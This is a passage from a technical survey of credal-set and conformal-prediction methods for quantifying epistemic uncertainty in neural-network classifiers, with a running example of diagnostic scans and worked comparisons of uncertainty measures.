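This is a strong argument for credal sets, but it differs somewhat from the one Levi, Walley and Joyce make. The set here describes variation in the world, such as differences between clinics, and would remain even if the forecaster knew everything about the clinics. Fröhlich and Williamson say that adding the forecaster's ignorance to their model is an open problem.

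Singh and colleagues instead introduce chance into the scoring. Before the forecaster reports a credal set, the user announces that a random draw will decide how much weight each end of the interval gets. For an interval from 0.1 to 0.9, equal weights give 0.5, and a weight of three quarters on the lower end gives 0.3. The user acts on that number, and the forecaster receives a share of the benefit. The forecaster doesn't know the draw in advance, and changing either end of the interval would change the number in nearly every possible draw, usually for the worse, so honest reporting is the only best strategy.

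The method depends on two conditions. The forecaster has to evaluate each possible report using the user's random weights, which removes the indecision that caused the impossibility result, and different probabilities have to call for different actions. A choice between treating and waiting doesn't meet the second condition, because reports of 0.5 and 0.9 both lead to treatment and so give the doctor the same benefit. Singh and colleagues leave the use of their score in machine learning to future research.

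## How neural networks are made to predict sets of probabilities

Researchers build credal sets for neural networks from sources such as disagreement among several networks, a range of priors, a tolerance for slightly worse models, or doubt about the labels. They need these sources because Walley's model derives a credal set from counts of identical patients, but a network that classifies scans can't, and it can't learn one from labels with an ordinary scoring rule either. The sets in this section all contain probability distributions, not labels, and their width means something different in almost every method.

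### The range of an ensemble

*Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification* (2024) describes the simplest construction, which works with any ensemble or with draws from a Bayesian network:

1. Run the scan through all the networks.
2. For each class, record the lowest and highest probability that any network outputs.
3. Output every distribution that stays within these limits and sums to one.

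For scan B, this gives a disease probability between 0.1 and 0.9. With more than two classes, the limits admit distributions that no mixture of the networks would produce. Suppose three networks output these probabilities:

| | Healthy | Viral | Bacterial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Network 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Network 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Limits | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.7 |

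The distribution (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is within the limits, but it isn't a mixture of the three predictions, because only network 1 gives "healthy" a probability as high as 0.6, and its other two values are 0.3 and 0.1. A related method, credal ensembling, keeps only the mixtures. It can also discard a chosen share of the networks, starting with those furthest from a central prediction (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026, *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*).

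If the user needs a single distribution, the wrapper computes the "intersection probability", which lies the same fraction of the way up every interval. Here the fraction is 0.46, which gives (0.33, 0.29, 0.38), while the ordinary average is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Two of the three networks and the average give "healthy" the highest probability, but the intersection probability is highest for "bacterial" because it depends only on the limits of each interval, not on how many networks are near each end.

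The width also depends on the number of networks, since adding one cannot shrink the range. If the networks' probabilities varied like draws from a bell curve, the gap between the lowest and the highest would average 1.1 standard deviations for two networks, 2.3 for five and 3.1 for ten. A hospital could widen its intervals by training more networks on the same data. But the wrapper's estimates of uncertainty improved with more predictions per image, so a larger ensemble may cover more of the plausible range.

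### Networks that output intervals

Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, in *Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, train each network to output an interval for every class. The last layer produces a midpoint $m_k$ and a half-length $h_k \ge 0$ for each raw score, and a modified softmax turns them into lower and upper probabilities:

$$\underline{p}_k = \frac{e^{m_k - h_k}}{e^{m_k - h_k} + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{m_j}}, \qquad \overline{p}_k = \frac{e^{m_k + h_k}}{e^{m_k + h_k} + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{m_j}}.$$

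With two classes, equal midpoints and half-lengths of 2.2, both classes get the interval from 0.1 to 0.9.

The loss has two parts. One is the usual log loss applied to the upper probability of the correct class, averaged over the whole batch. The other is the log loss of the lower probability, averaged over the hardest fraction $\delta$ of the batch. Wang and colleagues intend the hard examples to stand in for future data that differ from the training data. They choose $\delta$ between 0.5 and 1, and a smaller value gives wider intervals. They found that the intervals collapsed to single values at $\delta = 1$.

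Increasing the half-length of the correct class reduces the upper-probability loss at a rate of $1 - \overline{p}$ and raises the lower-probability loss at a rate of $(1 - \underline{p})/\delta$. On hard examples the increase is always larger, because $\underline{p}$ is below $\overline{p}$ and $\delta$ is at most 1, so training narrows the correct class's interval. A wider interval lowers the loss only on the easy examples, where $\overline{p}$ is usually close to 1 already and the reduction is small. At $\delta = 1$ every example counts as hard, so nothing stops the interval from closing.

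This makes it doubtful that the remaining width measures uncertainty about future data. Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of network in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* and found its output came close to a single distribution.

Wang and colleagues combine several networks by averaging the networks' lower limits and, separately, their upper limits. If one network outputs 0.1 to 0.3 and another outputs 0.7 to 0.9, the result is 0.4 to 0.6. The credal wrapper's approach would give 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging preserves the average width of the networks' intervals but loses the disagreement between them, which is the main information an ensemble adds.

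A later method trains ordinary networks with different emphasis on hard examples so that their predictions differ. In the version that Löhr and colleagues tested in 2026, one of ten networks trains on whole batches, another trains on only the half of each batch that it fits worst, and the rest train on fractions in between. The lowest and highest probabilities predicted for each class bound the credal set. Its width reflects how much the predictions change when training concentrates on hard examples.

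### Sets of priors

In *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023) use several priors instead of relying on one. The engineer chooses these priors and several likelihoods, which are assumptions about how the labels depend on the inputs and weights. For each pair of a prior and a likelihood, the computer approximates the posterior by variational inference and averages the predictions under it. The credal set contains all mixtures of these averages.

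A few priors can stand for infinitely many. Suppose the prior is a mixture $\beta\,p_1(w) + (1-\beta)\,p_2(w)$. Bayes' rule then gives a mixture of the two posteriors, with a weight on the first of

$$\frac{\beta\,p_1(D)}{\beta\,p_1(D) + (1-\beta)\,p_2(D)},$$

where $p_i(D)$ is the probability of the training data under prior $i$. As $\beta$ goes from 0 to 1, so does this weight. Training with the two original priors is therefore enough to cover every mixture of them.

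The width of the predicted set depends on how different the chosen priors are and how far the data override them. For their 2026 comparison, Löhr and colleagues used ten priors, all centred on zero, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 3.0. For each image, they averaged 20 draws from each posterior.

Averaging over each posterior can remove disagreement that the credal set should represent. For example, each of the ten posteriors might be split evenly between weights that give scan B a disease probability of 0.9 and weights that give it 0.1. All ten averages would then be 0.5, so the credal set would contain only that value. The method captures sensitivity to the prior, which is only one part of epistemic uncertainty.

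The method also takes a lot of computation, since ten priors and three likelihoods require 30 Bayesian networks. Caprio and colleagues recommend ordinary training when speed matters most.

### Every model that explains the data nearly as well

Relative likelihood requires no prior. The likelihood $L(h)$ of a model $h$ is the probability it gives to all the observed training labels. Its relative likelihood compares this with the best model available:

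$$\gamma(h) = \frac{L(h)}{\max_{h'} L(h')}.$$

The engineer picks a plausibility level $a$ between 0 and 1 and keeps every model with $\gamma(h) \ge a$. The credal set for a scan contains the predictions of all these models.

Suppose the first $k$ patients in a group with identical scans are all healthy. A disease probability of $p$ gives this result a likelihood of $(1-p)^k$, and the best value, $p = 0$, gives it a likelihood of 1. The plausible values therefore satisfy $(1-p)^k \ge a$, so the upper probability of disease is

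$$\overline{p} = 1 - a^{1/k}.$$

| Upper probability of disease | 10 healthy patients | 100 healthy patients |
|---|---|---|
| Relative likelihood, $a = 0.05$ | 0.259 | 0.030 |
| Relative likelihood, $a = 0.95$ | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Walley's model, $s = 2$ | 0.167 | 0.020 |

The best single estimate is 0 in both columns, although ten patients are far weaker evidence than a hundred. At the upper limit, the chance of seeing $k$ healthy patients in a row is $a$. A level of 0.05 therefore rules out only disease probabilities that give the observed result less than a 5% chance. A level of 0.95 is much stricter. After ten healthy patients, it rules out a disease probability of 1%, which would give a 90% chance of seeing ten healthy patients in a row.

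Yet Löhr and colleagues used a level of 0.95 for the neural-network versions of this method in 2026, because earlier tests had favoured it for detecting unfamiliar images. A setting that works well for detection may not describe the plausible probabilities well, as with the penalty in evidential networks.

Nobody can list every plausible neural network, so Löhr and colleagues proposed an approximation in 2025:

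1. Train one network as well as possible, to serve as the reference.
2. Give each further network a target for its relative likelihood, with the targets spread between $a$ and 1.
3. Start each of these networks with a large constant (they use 100) as the bias for one class's raw score, choosing a different class each time.
4. Stop training each network when it reaches its target.
5. Take the lowest and highest probability for each class.

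Steps 2 and 3 are included because ordinary ensemble members tend to cluster around the best model and miss much of the plausible range. The large constants make the networks initially assign almost all probability to different classes, so the credal set starts close to total ignorance and shrinks during training. With ordinary random starts, the set is small from the beginning because all the networks assign nearly equal probabilities to the classes.

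The level $a$ controls a trade-off between coverage (how often the set contains the true distribution) and precision. In their coin example, six of ten tosses of a fair coin land heads. The best estimate of the probability of heads is 0.6, and the true value of 0.5 has a relative likelihood of 0.82. A set with $a = 0.9$ therefore excludes the true value. Lowering $a$ to 0.8 includes it but makes the set wider.

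### Decalibrating one network

*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) applies relative likelihood to a single trained network. Decalibration changes the network's raw scores, as temperature scaling does, but to make the probabilities worse rather than more accurate. It stops when the fit to the training labels becomes implausible.

For each class $k$, the computer adds a number $t$ to that class's raw score on every training example. It searches for the lowest and highest values of $t$ that keep the relative likelihood at or above $a$. These limits, $t_k^-$ and $t_k^+$, then apply to every new input. If the network gives class $k$ a probability of $p_k$, the upper limit is

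$$\overline{p}_k = \frac{p_k\,e^{t_k^+}}{1 - p_k + p_k\,e^{t_k^+}},$$

and the lower limit uses $t_k^-$ instead.

The method requires no retraining and no access to the network's weights, so Hofman and colleagues could use it with CLIP, which matches images to text, and TabPFN, which works on tables of data. Both are large models, and training an ensemble of either is impractical. They also studied a more general version that shifts all the raw scores at once, but its lower limits are hard to compute.

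Once the engineer has fixed the shifts, the interval depends only on $p_k$, so the credal set contains no information about the scan that the softmax probabilities didn't already contain. With shifts of −0.5 and 0.5, an output of 0.5 always becomes 0.38 to 0.62, and an output of 0.95 always becomes 0.92 to 0.97. If the network outputs 0.5 for both a familiar but ambiguous scan and a scan unlike any in the training set, both get the same interval. If it outputs 0.95 for a scan of a knee, the interval is as narrow as for a textbook case of lung disease with the same output. The general version has the same limitation.

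### Beliefs about groups of classes

Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, trains networks to output beliefs about both single classes and groups of classes. The belief in a group is the lower probability that the true class belongs to it. These beliefs can be converted into masses, which measure how much the evidence supports a group without favouring any class inside it. Suppose {disease} has a mass of 0.1, {no disease} has 0.1, and {disease, no disease} has 0.8. The lower probability of disease is 0.1 and the upper probability is 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, so the width of the interval between them is 0.8, the mass on {disease, no disease}.

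Ten classes form 1,023 non-empty groups, and a thousand classes form far too many for any network to handle. Manchingal's random-set networks therefore use all the single classes and a limited number of larger groups, for example 20.

It is less clear how such a network could learn the right masses. Suppose the training target for each group is 1 if it contains the true class and 0 if it doesn't, and the loss is cross-entropy. The best output for a group is how often it contains the true class. If 70% of patients with a certain scan are ill, the best beliefs are 0.7 for {disease} and 0.3 for {no disease}. These add to one, which leaves no mass for {disease, no disease}, however few patients there were. A perfectly trained network would therefore output a single distribution, and any width could only come from imperfect training.

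### Virtual patients

*Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) builds on posterior networks, which measure the evidence for each class as a virtual count of similar training examples. Like other evidential networks, they add one to each count and divide by the new total to get the predicted probabilities.

One method trains several networks from different random seeds and takes all mixtures of their predictions as the credal set. Suppose each network estimates the probability of a disease from counts of virtual patients with and without it, after adding one to each count. A network with counts of 8 and 0 outputs 9/10. If another has the reverse counts, it outputs 1/10, and the credal set runs from 0.1 to 0.9.

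If a scan resembles nothing in the training data, so that every network's virtual counts are zero, each network outputs exactly 0.5. The credal set then contains only that value, so it is narrowest when there is no evidence. The classifier would probably abstain, since it can do so when total uncertainty is too high, but it would report the uncertainty as aleatoric. Replacing the single flat prior with Walley's set of priors would give an interval from 0 to 1 for the same counts.

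Caprio and colleagues report that their measure of epistemic uncertainty separates familiar from unfamiliar images well. The virtual counts in those experiments presumably differed between networks rather than all falling to zero.

### Learning from imprecise labels

In the methods described so far, every training example has one definite label. Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, train on credal sets instead. If seven of ten radiologists say that a scan shows disease, an ordinary "soft" label gives disease a probability of 0.7. Wang and Chau's label allows every probability from 0.7 to 1, because it treats the most popular class's share of the votes as a minimum and lets the remaining 0.3 go to any class, including disease.

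The network has two final layers on top of shared ones. Each minimizes its own loss, the pessimistic layer under the least favourable distribution that the label allows and the optimistic layer under the most favourable one. For log loss, finding these distributions takes almost no computation. The worst case gives all the probability that the label leaves unassigned to the pessimistic layer's least probable class, and the best case gives it to the optimistic layer's most probable class. The credal set contains both outputs and everything between them.

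For the scan with seven votes out of ten, a network flexible enough to fit every label would learn a pessimistic output of 0.7 and an optimistic one of 1. These would bound the set, and the midpoint, 0.85, would serve as the single prediction. Seven hundred votes out of a thousand would give the same interval, so its width doesn't reflect the number of radiologists. The interval also extends only upward from the observed share, so it would miss the true value if 65% of all radiologists would call the scan diseased.

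An even split gives the widest set possible for two classes, from 0.5 to 1. Scan A, whose image is ambiguous, might well divide radiologists this way, although consulting more of them would not change the answer. Wang and Chau distinguish the uncertainty in their sets, which concerns what the annotations leave open, from uncertainty due to limited data. A hospital that used the sets to measure missing training data would be misreading them. Wang and Chau report a good overall balance of accuracy, calibration and selective prediction. *Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) uses sets built from different annotators and environments for robust training.

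### How large is a credal set?

To rank scans by epistemic uncertainty, a hospital needs to reduce each credal set $Q$ to a number. The measure that most of these papers use is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy of any distribution in the set:

$$\max_{p \in Q} H(p) - \min_{p \in Q} H(p).$$

For scan B, the entropy is highest at 0.5 (1 bit) and lowest at 0.1 and 0.9 (0.469 bits), so the difference is 0.531 bits. This equals the mutual information of the two-network ensemble, because the ensemble's average happens to be 0.5.

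The generalised Hartley measure starts from the idea that the uncertainty about a group of $n$ possible classes is $\log_2 n$ bits. It weights this amount by the mass $m(A)$ on each group $A$, which one can calculate from lower probabilities:

$$\text{GH}(Q) = \sum_{A} m(A)\,\log_2 |A|, \qquad m(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} (-1)^{|A| - |B|}\,\underline{P}(B).$$

For scan B, the result is 0.8 bits, because the only group with more than one class has a mass of 0.8.

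Chau, Caprio and Muandet proposed maximum mean imprecision in 2025. In its simplest form, it is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event:

$$\text{MMI}(Q) = \max_A\,\big(\overline{P}(A) - \underline{P}(A)\big).$$

Maximum mean imprecision is 0.8 for scan B. With two classes, it and the Hartley measure both equal the width of the probability interval. With more classes, they can differ. For complete ignorance about four classes, the Hartley measure is 2 bits and maximum mean imprecision is 1.

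*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of uncertainty based on distance. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Its measure of epistemic uncertainty is half the largest distance between any two distributions in the set, which is 0.4 for scan B.

| Interval for the disease | Entropy difference | Hartley | Maximum mean imprecision | Half the largest distance |
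|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.531 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.722 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The entropy difference is a poor measure of how imprecise a set of probabilities is. Halving scan B's interval to 0.1–0.5 doesn't change it. It is also about 25 times as large for 0–0.2 as for 0.4–0.6, although both intervals have the same width. González-García and colleagues object that it is just one entropy subtracted from another, with no clear meaning of its own.

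The same objection applies when researchers subtract the Hartley measure from the highest entropy to get aleatoric uncertainty. For scan B, this gives 0.2 bits, although the lowest entropy in the set is 0.469 bits.

The Hartley measure has better mathematical properties but quickly becomes impractical to compute. The number of steps grows as $3^K$ with the number of classes $K$, from about 59,000 for 10 classes to 3.5 billion for 20. The entropy difference requires an iterative search for the highest entropy on every scan. When there are many classes, Wang and colleagues shorten this search by merging all but the leading ones into a single class. Maximum mean imprecision can require checking every event, although faster formulas exist for some kinds of set. It also uses only upper and lower probabilities, so it can't distinguish two credal sets that share them.

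The distance-based measure of epistemic uncertainty is always half the maximum mean imprecision, as defined here, so the two rank scans identically. The advance is in how the distance-based measure is computed. For a set made of mixtures of $M$ predictions, comparing the predictions in pairs is enough, so ten networks require 45 comparisons regardless of the number of classes. In tests by González-García and colleagues on 59 small datasets with at most ten classes, their measure took an average of 0.004 seconds per test set, compared with 8.7 seconds for the Hartley measure and 9.3 seconds for the entropy difference.

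They give each distribution in the set its own aleatoric uncertainty, equal to one minus the probability of its most likely class, so scan B's ranges from 0.1 to 0.5. Total uncertainty is one minus the highest lower probability of any class, which is 0.9 for scan B. They acknowledge that the approach is sensitive to outliers, because a single badly trained network can determine the largest distance.

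### Errors that all the networks share

Measures computed from a credal set cannot detect ignorance that the set does not reflect. Suppose all the networks misread the new scanner's brighter images in the same way, and output 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 for a healthy patient. The credal set then runs from 0.95 to 0.97, and all four measures show almost no epistemic uncertainty.

In 2026, Löhr and colleagues identified a common weakness in credal predictors. Most derive their sets from disagreement among models trained on the same data, so the width of a set depends more on how the models were trained than on the input. Different random starts, priors or stopping points may make the models disagree, but not necessarily on the scans they get wrong.

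Relative likelihood doesn't avoid the problem in practice, even though its definition includes every plausible model and not just the ones that training happens to find. A large network can usually memorize one more scan with either label while still fitting all the others, so the full set of plausible networks would include some that output nearly 0 for a new scan and some that output nearly 1. The exact interval would be close to 0 to 1 for every new scan, even one that resembles thousands of training examples. An algorithm gets a useful interval only by searching part of the plausible set, so the interval's width depends on where it searches.

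One alternative to comparing whole networks is CreWare, a method that Löhr and colleagues introduced in 2026. It sets the width of the set of probabilities for each input according to how many similar training examples there are. However, it still relies on a trained network to measure similarity. If that network represents healthy tissue from the new scanner in the same way as diseased tissue from the old one, CreWare will count many training examples as evidence for the wrong diagnosis.

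## The case for predicting a set of labels

A biopsy can show whether a prediction set, such as {viral, bacterial}, contains a patient's condition, but nobody can check whether a credal set is right about an individual patient.

Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, mention three common ways to choose the labels:

- Conformal prediction picks them so that the set contains the true label at a target rate, such as 90% of the time.
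- Utility maximisation gives a score to every possible set, with small correct sets scoring highest, and picks the set with the best expected score.
- Credal classification keeps every label that a credal set does not rule out.

### Conformal prediction with 19 scans

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered conformal prediction in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). The version most engineers use, split conformal prediction, needs a trained network and some labelled cases that were not used in training. Suppose the hospital has 19 such scans, three possible labels and an accepted error rate of 10%.

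1. Give each of the 19 scans a score, equal to one minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A high score means that the network did badly.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Find the score at position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate and $n$ is the number of scans. Here $0.9 \times 20 = 18$, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.7.
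4. For a new scan, include every label with a score of at most 0.7, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.3.

If the network's output is 0.55 for healthy, 0.35 for viral and 0.10 for bacterial, the prediction set is {healthy, viral}. If it is 0.92 for healthy, the set is {healthy}.

To see why this works, add the new patient's score for the true label to the other 19. If all 20 patients come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to be in any of the 20 positions. It is therefore among the 18 lowest with a probability of 18/20, and those are exactly the cases in which the set contains the true label. In general,

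$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $C(X_{n+1})$ is the prediction set for the new input.

This assumes exchangeability, which means that the 20 cases would be just as probable in any other order. Patients drawn independently from an unchanging source satisfy this assumption. The method doesn't require a good network, but a bad one produces high scores, which raise the threshold and make the sets large. With fewer than nine scans, the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list, so the set has to include every label.

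The 90% is also an average over all the sets of calibration scans the hospital might have collected. With 19 scans, about one hospital in twelve would get a threshold with a true coverage below 80%. With 999, coverage would usually be between 88% and 92%.

As Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, most methods make a prediction and then estimate its uncertainty, while conformal prediction fixes the level of confidence first and adjusts the prediction to fit.

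### Coverage on average and coverage for each patient

Suppose 90% of the patients are adults and 10% are children. If the sets contain the true label for 95% of the adults and only 45% of the children, average coverage is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.90$, and the guarantee holds. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A network that has memorised 90% of a population and learned nothing else can reach 90% coverage while failing on everyone it hasn't seen.

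Ideally, coverage would be 90% for every possible scan, but no method can guarantee this from a finite sample without either making strong assumptions about the data or producing sets too large to be useful. The hospital could calibrate separately for children, which would guarantee 90% coverage for children on average. It would need at least nine labelled scans of children to get any threshold, and many more to get a stable one. As with calibration checks, finer groups would soon contain too few scans.

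A different score can make coverage more even across inputs. Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that the simple score tends to cover easy inputs more often than hard ones. In the alternative, called adaptive prediction sets, a label's score is the total probability of all the labels ranked above it, plus a random fraction of its own probability. In our example, the score for "viral" would be between 0.55 and 0.90, and the score for "bacterial" between 0.90 and 1. If the network's probabilities were exactly right, a threshold of 0.9 would give 90% coverage for every scan. In practice they aren't, so more even coverage isn't guaranteed.

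### A reward for small correct sets

The second route starts from a single distribution and a formula for how much a set is worth. The usual choice is utility-discounted accuracy, which gives a set $S$ the value

$$U(S, y) = \frac{1}{|S|}\left(c + \frac{1-c}{|S|}\right)$$

if it contains the true label $y$, and 0 if it doesn't. Here $|S|$ is the number of labels in the set, and $c$ controls the reward for caution. Two common settings are 1.6 and 2.2.

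| Value of a correct set | One label | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 1$ | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| $c = 1.6$ | 1 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| $c = 2.2$ | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

With $c = 1$, reporting two labels gets the same expected score as picking one of them at random. The other settings add 0.15 or 0.30 for reporting both labels instead of guessing between them.

For scan A, either single label has an expected value of 0.5, while the pair has a guaranteed value of 0.65 or 0.80. The pair is therefore the best answer even if the hospital has seen ten thousand such patients and knows that exactly half of them are ill. With two classes, the pair is the best answer whenever neither label has a probability above 0.65 (or 0.80).

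Predicting sets can raise a classifier's utility-discounted accuracy when labels are random as well as when knowledge is missing, so a good score doesn't show that a credal classifier has identified where it lacks knowledge. An experiment is also unfair if it lets a credal classifier output sets but forces a precise one to choose a single label, because the precise classifier could use the same formula to choose sets.

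Finding the best set is quick, even though a thousand classes have about $2^{1000}$ possible sets. All correct sets of a given size are worth the same, so the best set of each size contains the most probable labels. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* that a computer only has to sort the classes by probability and compare the sets containing the top one, the top two and so on. For the scan with probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, and $c = 1.6$, the best single label is worth 0.55, the best pair $0.90 \times 0.65 = 0.585$, and all three labels 0.47, so the best set is again {healthy, viral}.

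The value of caution depends on the user, and Lopes de Souza and colleagues propose measuring it by asking a doctor to choose between two classifiers based on their results. For example, one always gives a single label and is right 80% of the time. The other gives a correct single label for 65% of patients and a pair containing the correct label for another 20%. At $c = 2$, a correct pair is worth 0.75, so both classifiers score 0.80. A doctor who prefers the cautious one must have a $c$ above 2, and each further comparison can halve the remaining range. However, the formula treats all wrong answers alike. Lopes de Souza and colleagues note that some users might prefer a wrong pair to a wrong single label, because a pair is at least a sign that the prediction is unreliable.

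### Labels that a credal set leaves open

The third route drops a label only if the credal set rules it out, for example because another label is more probable under every distribution in the set (the maximality rule). For scan B, disease is the more probable label if its probability is 0.9, but no disease is more probable if that probability is 0.1, so both labels stay. If the hospital then learned that the true probability of disease was 0.52, only {disease} would remain. Apart from exact ties such as scan A, this route gives several labels only when too little is known to tell which is more probable.

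However, {disease} would be wrong for 48% of those patients. The set contains the labels that might be most probable, which is different from the conditions the patient might have. Someone who wants 90% coverage needs both labels here, as does someone who maximises utility-discounted accuracy with either of the common settings.

Javanmardi and colleagues use credal sets to get coverage as well. In their example, label A has a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, B between 0.3 and 0.4, and C between 0 and 0.1. If the credal set is correct, {A, B} contains the true label with a probability of at least 0.9 for this particular input. This is stronger than the conformal guarantee, which holds only on average across inputs.

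Their method gives each label $k$ a probability $b_k$ of being in the set, and looks for the smallest expected set:

$$\min_{b} \sum_k b_k \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_k b_k\, p_k \ge 1-\alpha \ \text{ for every } p \text{ in the credal set.}$$

For scan B, the solution at $\alpha = 0.1$ includes each label 90% of the time, for an expected size of 1.8. Scan A has the same expected size, although its credal set contains only one distribution. Javanmardi and colleagues prove that shrinking a credal set never makes the prediction set larger, but the prediction set can stay the same size, as it does for these scans.

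The bigger problem is that real credal sets are often wrong. With credal sets from ensembles on CIFAR-10, average coverage was 90%, but only 52% of the images individually reached 90%. On a two-class medical image dataset, only 33% did.

They then adjusted the method on images labeled by many annotators, whose votes approximate the true class probabilities. The shares rose to 90% and 94%. Average set size rose from 1.09 to 1.45 on CIFAR-10, and from 1.36 to 1.93 on the medical images, where the maximum is 2, so the method reached its coverage on the medical images mostly by returning both labels. With a single ordinary label per image, the adjustment made no difference on CIFAR-10.

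### What the size of a set measures

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, treats a large prediction set as a sign of high uncertainty. But conformal prediction gives scan A and scan B the same set if it uses the ensemble's average probabilities. Both averages are 0.5, so each label has a score of 0.5 for both scans. Both scans therefore get {disease, no disease} if the threshold is at least 0.5, and an empty set if it is lower.

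*Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025) addresses a related problem, that standard conformal predictions can be misleadingly narrow where training data are scarce. It adds a measure of epistemic uncertainty to the score, so that the sets grow for unusual inputs. Both versions have the same coverage guarantee, so the case for the change is that it puts the extra labels where they are more likely to be needed.

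Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Predictive Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction*, look for more information in the calculation that produces the set. Each label $y$ has a conformal p-value,

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at least as high as the label's}}{1 + n},$$

and the 90% set contains the labels with p-values above 0.1. They raise the largest p-value to 1 and treat the largest p-value in any group of labels as the group's upper probability. This defines a credal set, and the conformal set is the smallest set of labels to which every distribution in it gives a probability of at least 90%.

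Two scans can have the same prediction set and very different credal sets:

| | Healthy | Viral | Bacterial | 90% set | Probability of healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scan | 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | {healthy, viral} | 0.85 to 1 |
| Second scan | 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | {healthy, viral} | 0.10 to 1 |

The maximum mean imprecision of such a credal set (the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event) equals the second-largest p-value. It is 0.15 for the first scan and 0.90 for the second, which fits the intuition that the second is harder. They also propose a measure that uses all the p-values, sorted from largest to smallest:

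$$\sum_{k=2}^{K} \big(\pi_{(k-1)} - \pi_{(k)}\big)\,\pi_{(k)}.$$

This gives $0.85 \times 0.15 + 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.1325$ for the first scan and $0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.85 \times 0.05 = 0.1325$ for the second, so it does not capture the difference that motivated the work.

In their experiments, both measures generally did better than set size. When they let a model abstain on its most uncertain images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the area under the accuracy curve was about 88 for both measures and between 82 and 87 for set size, depending on the error rate. When they used the measures to choose which examples to label next in a 26-class dataset of letters, final accuracy was 82.0% and 81.4% with the two measures and 80.8% to 81.3% with set size.

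Part of this advantage may have little to do with epistemic uncertainty. Set size can take only a few values, so many inputs tie, and almost any finer measure of difficulty would usefully break some of those ties. Chau and colleagues also found that the gap narrowed when there were more classes and therefore more possible set sizes. Since the p-values depend only on the network's output and a fixed list of calibration scores, an ensemble that reports its average would still give the same result for scans A and B.

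Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, does contain information that could distinguish them. For each possible label of the new scan, it adds the scan with that label to the data, retrains the network, and tests whether the label fits in with the rest. This takes much more computation than the split version, but it needs no separate calibration set and can use all the data for training, so researchers expected its sets to be smaller.

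The sets aren't always smaller, and Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026) explain why in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*. Training on more data improves the network, which shrinks the sets. But training on the new scan with a candidate label also raises that label's probability, even if the label is wrong, and this can enlarge the sets. Zargarbashi and colleagues call the size of this increase "formability". When there are few similar scans, little counteracts the increase.

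For a Bayesian model, there is an exact link to epistemic uncertainty. If $w$ is a label's average probability before the update and $\Phi$ is its formability, then

$$\text{Var}(p) = w\,\Phi,$$

where the variance is over the plausible models. For scan B, the networks give disease probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so $w = 0.5$. If we now add the scan with the label "disease", Bayes' rule gives the networks weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the average rises to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. The formability is 0.32, and half of that is 0.16, the same variance as in the earlier split. For scan A, both networks stay at 0.5, so the formability is zero.

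In tests on CIFAR-10 and a network of linked documents, full sets were larger than split sets when calibration data were scarce, but became smaller than split sets as the data grew. This fits the theory, because formability falls as the model learns more. The difference in set size is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty because it reduces a continuous quantity to a yes or no for each label, so Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend using formability directly. In many of their tests, formability detected errors about as well as the best existing methods. However, it requires retraining for every candidate label, and the exact link doesn't hold for ordinary deep networks.

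### When the data change

Suppose the hospital opens its children's ward and half the patients are now children. If coverage is still 95% for adults and 45% for children, the average falls from 90% to $0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.45 = 0.70$. The guarantee no longer applies because the new patients aren't exchangeable with the old ones, even though the network and the threshold are unchanged. The hospital can't see the drop until it has some diagnoses to compare with the sets. Manchingal describes this loss of coverage as a limitation of conformal methods.

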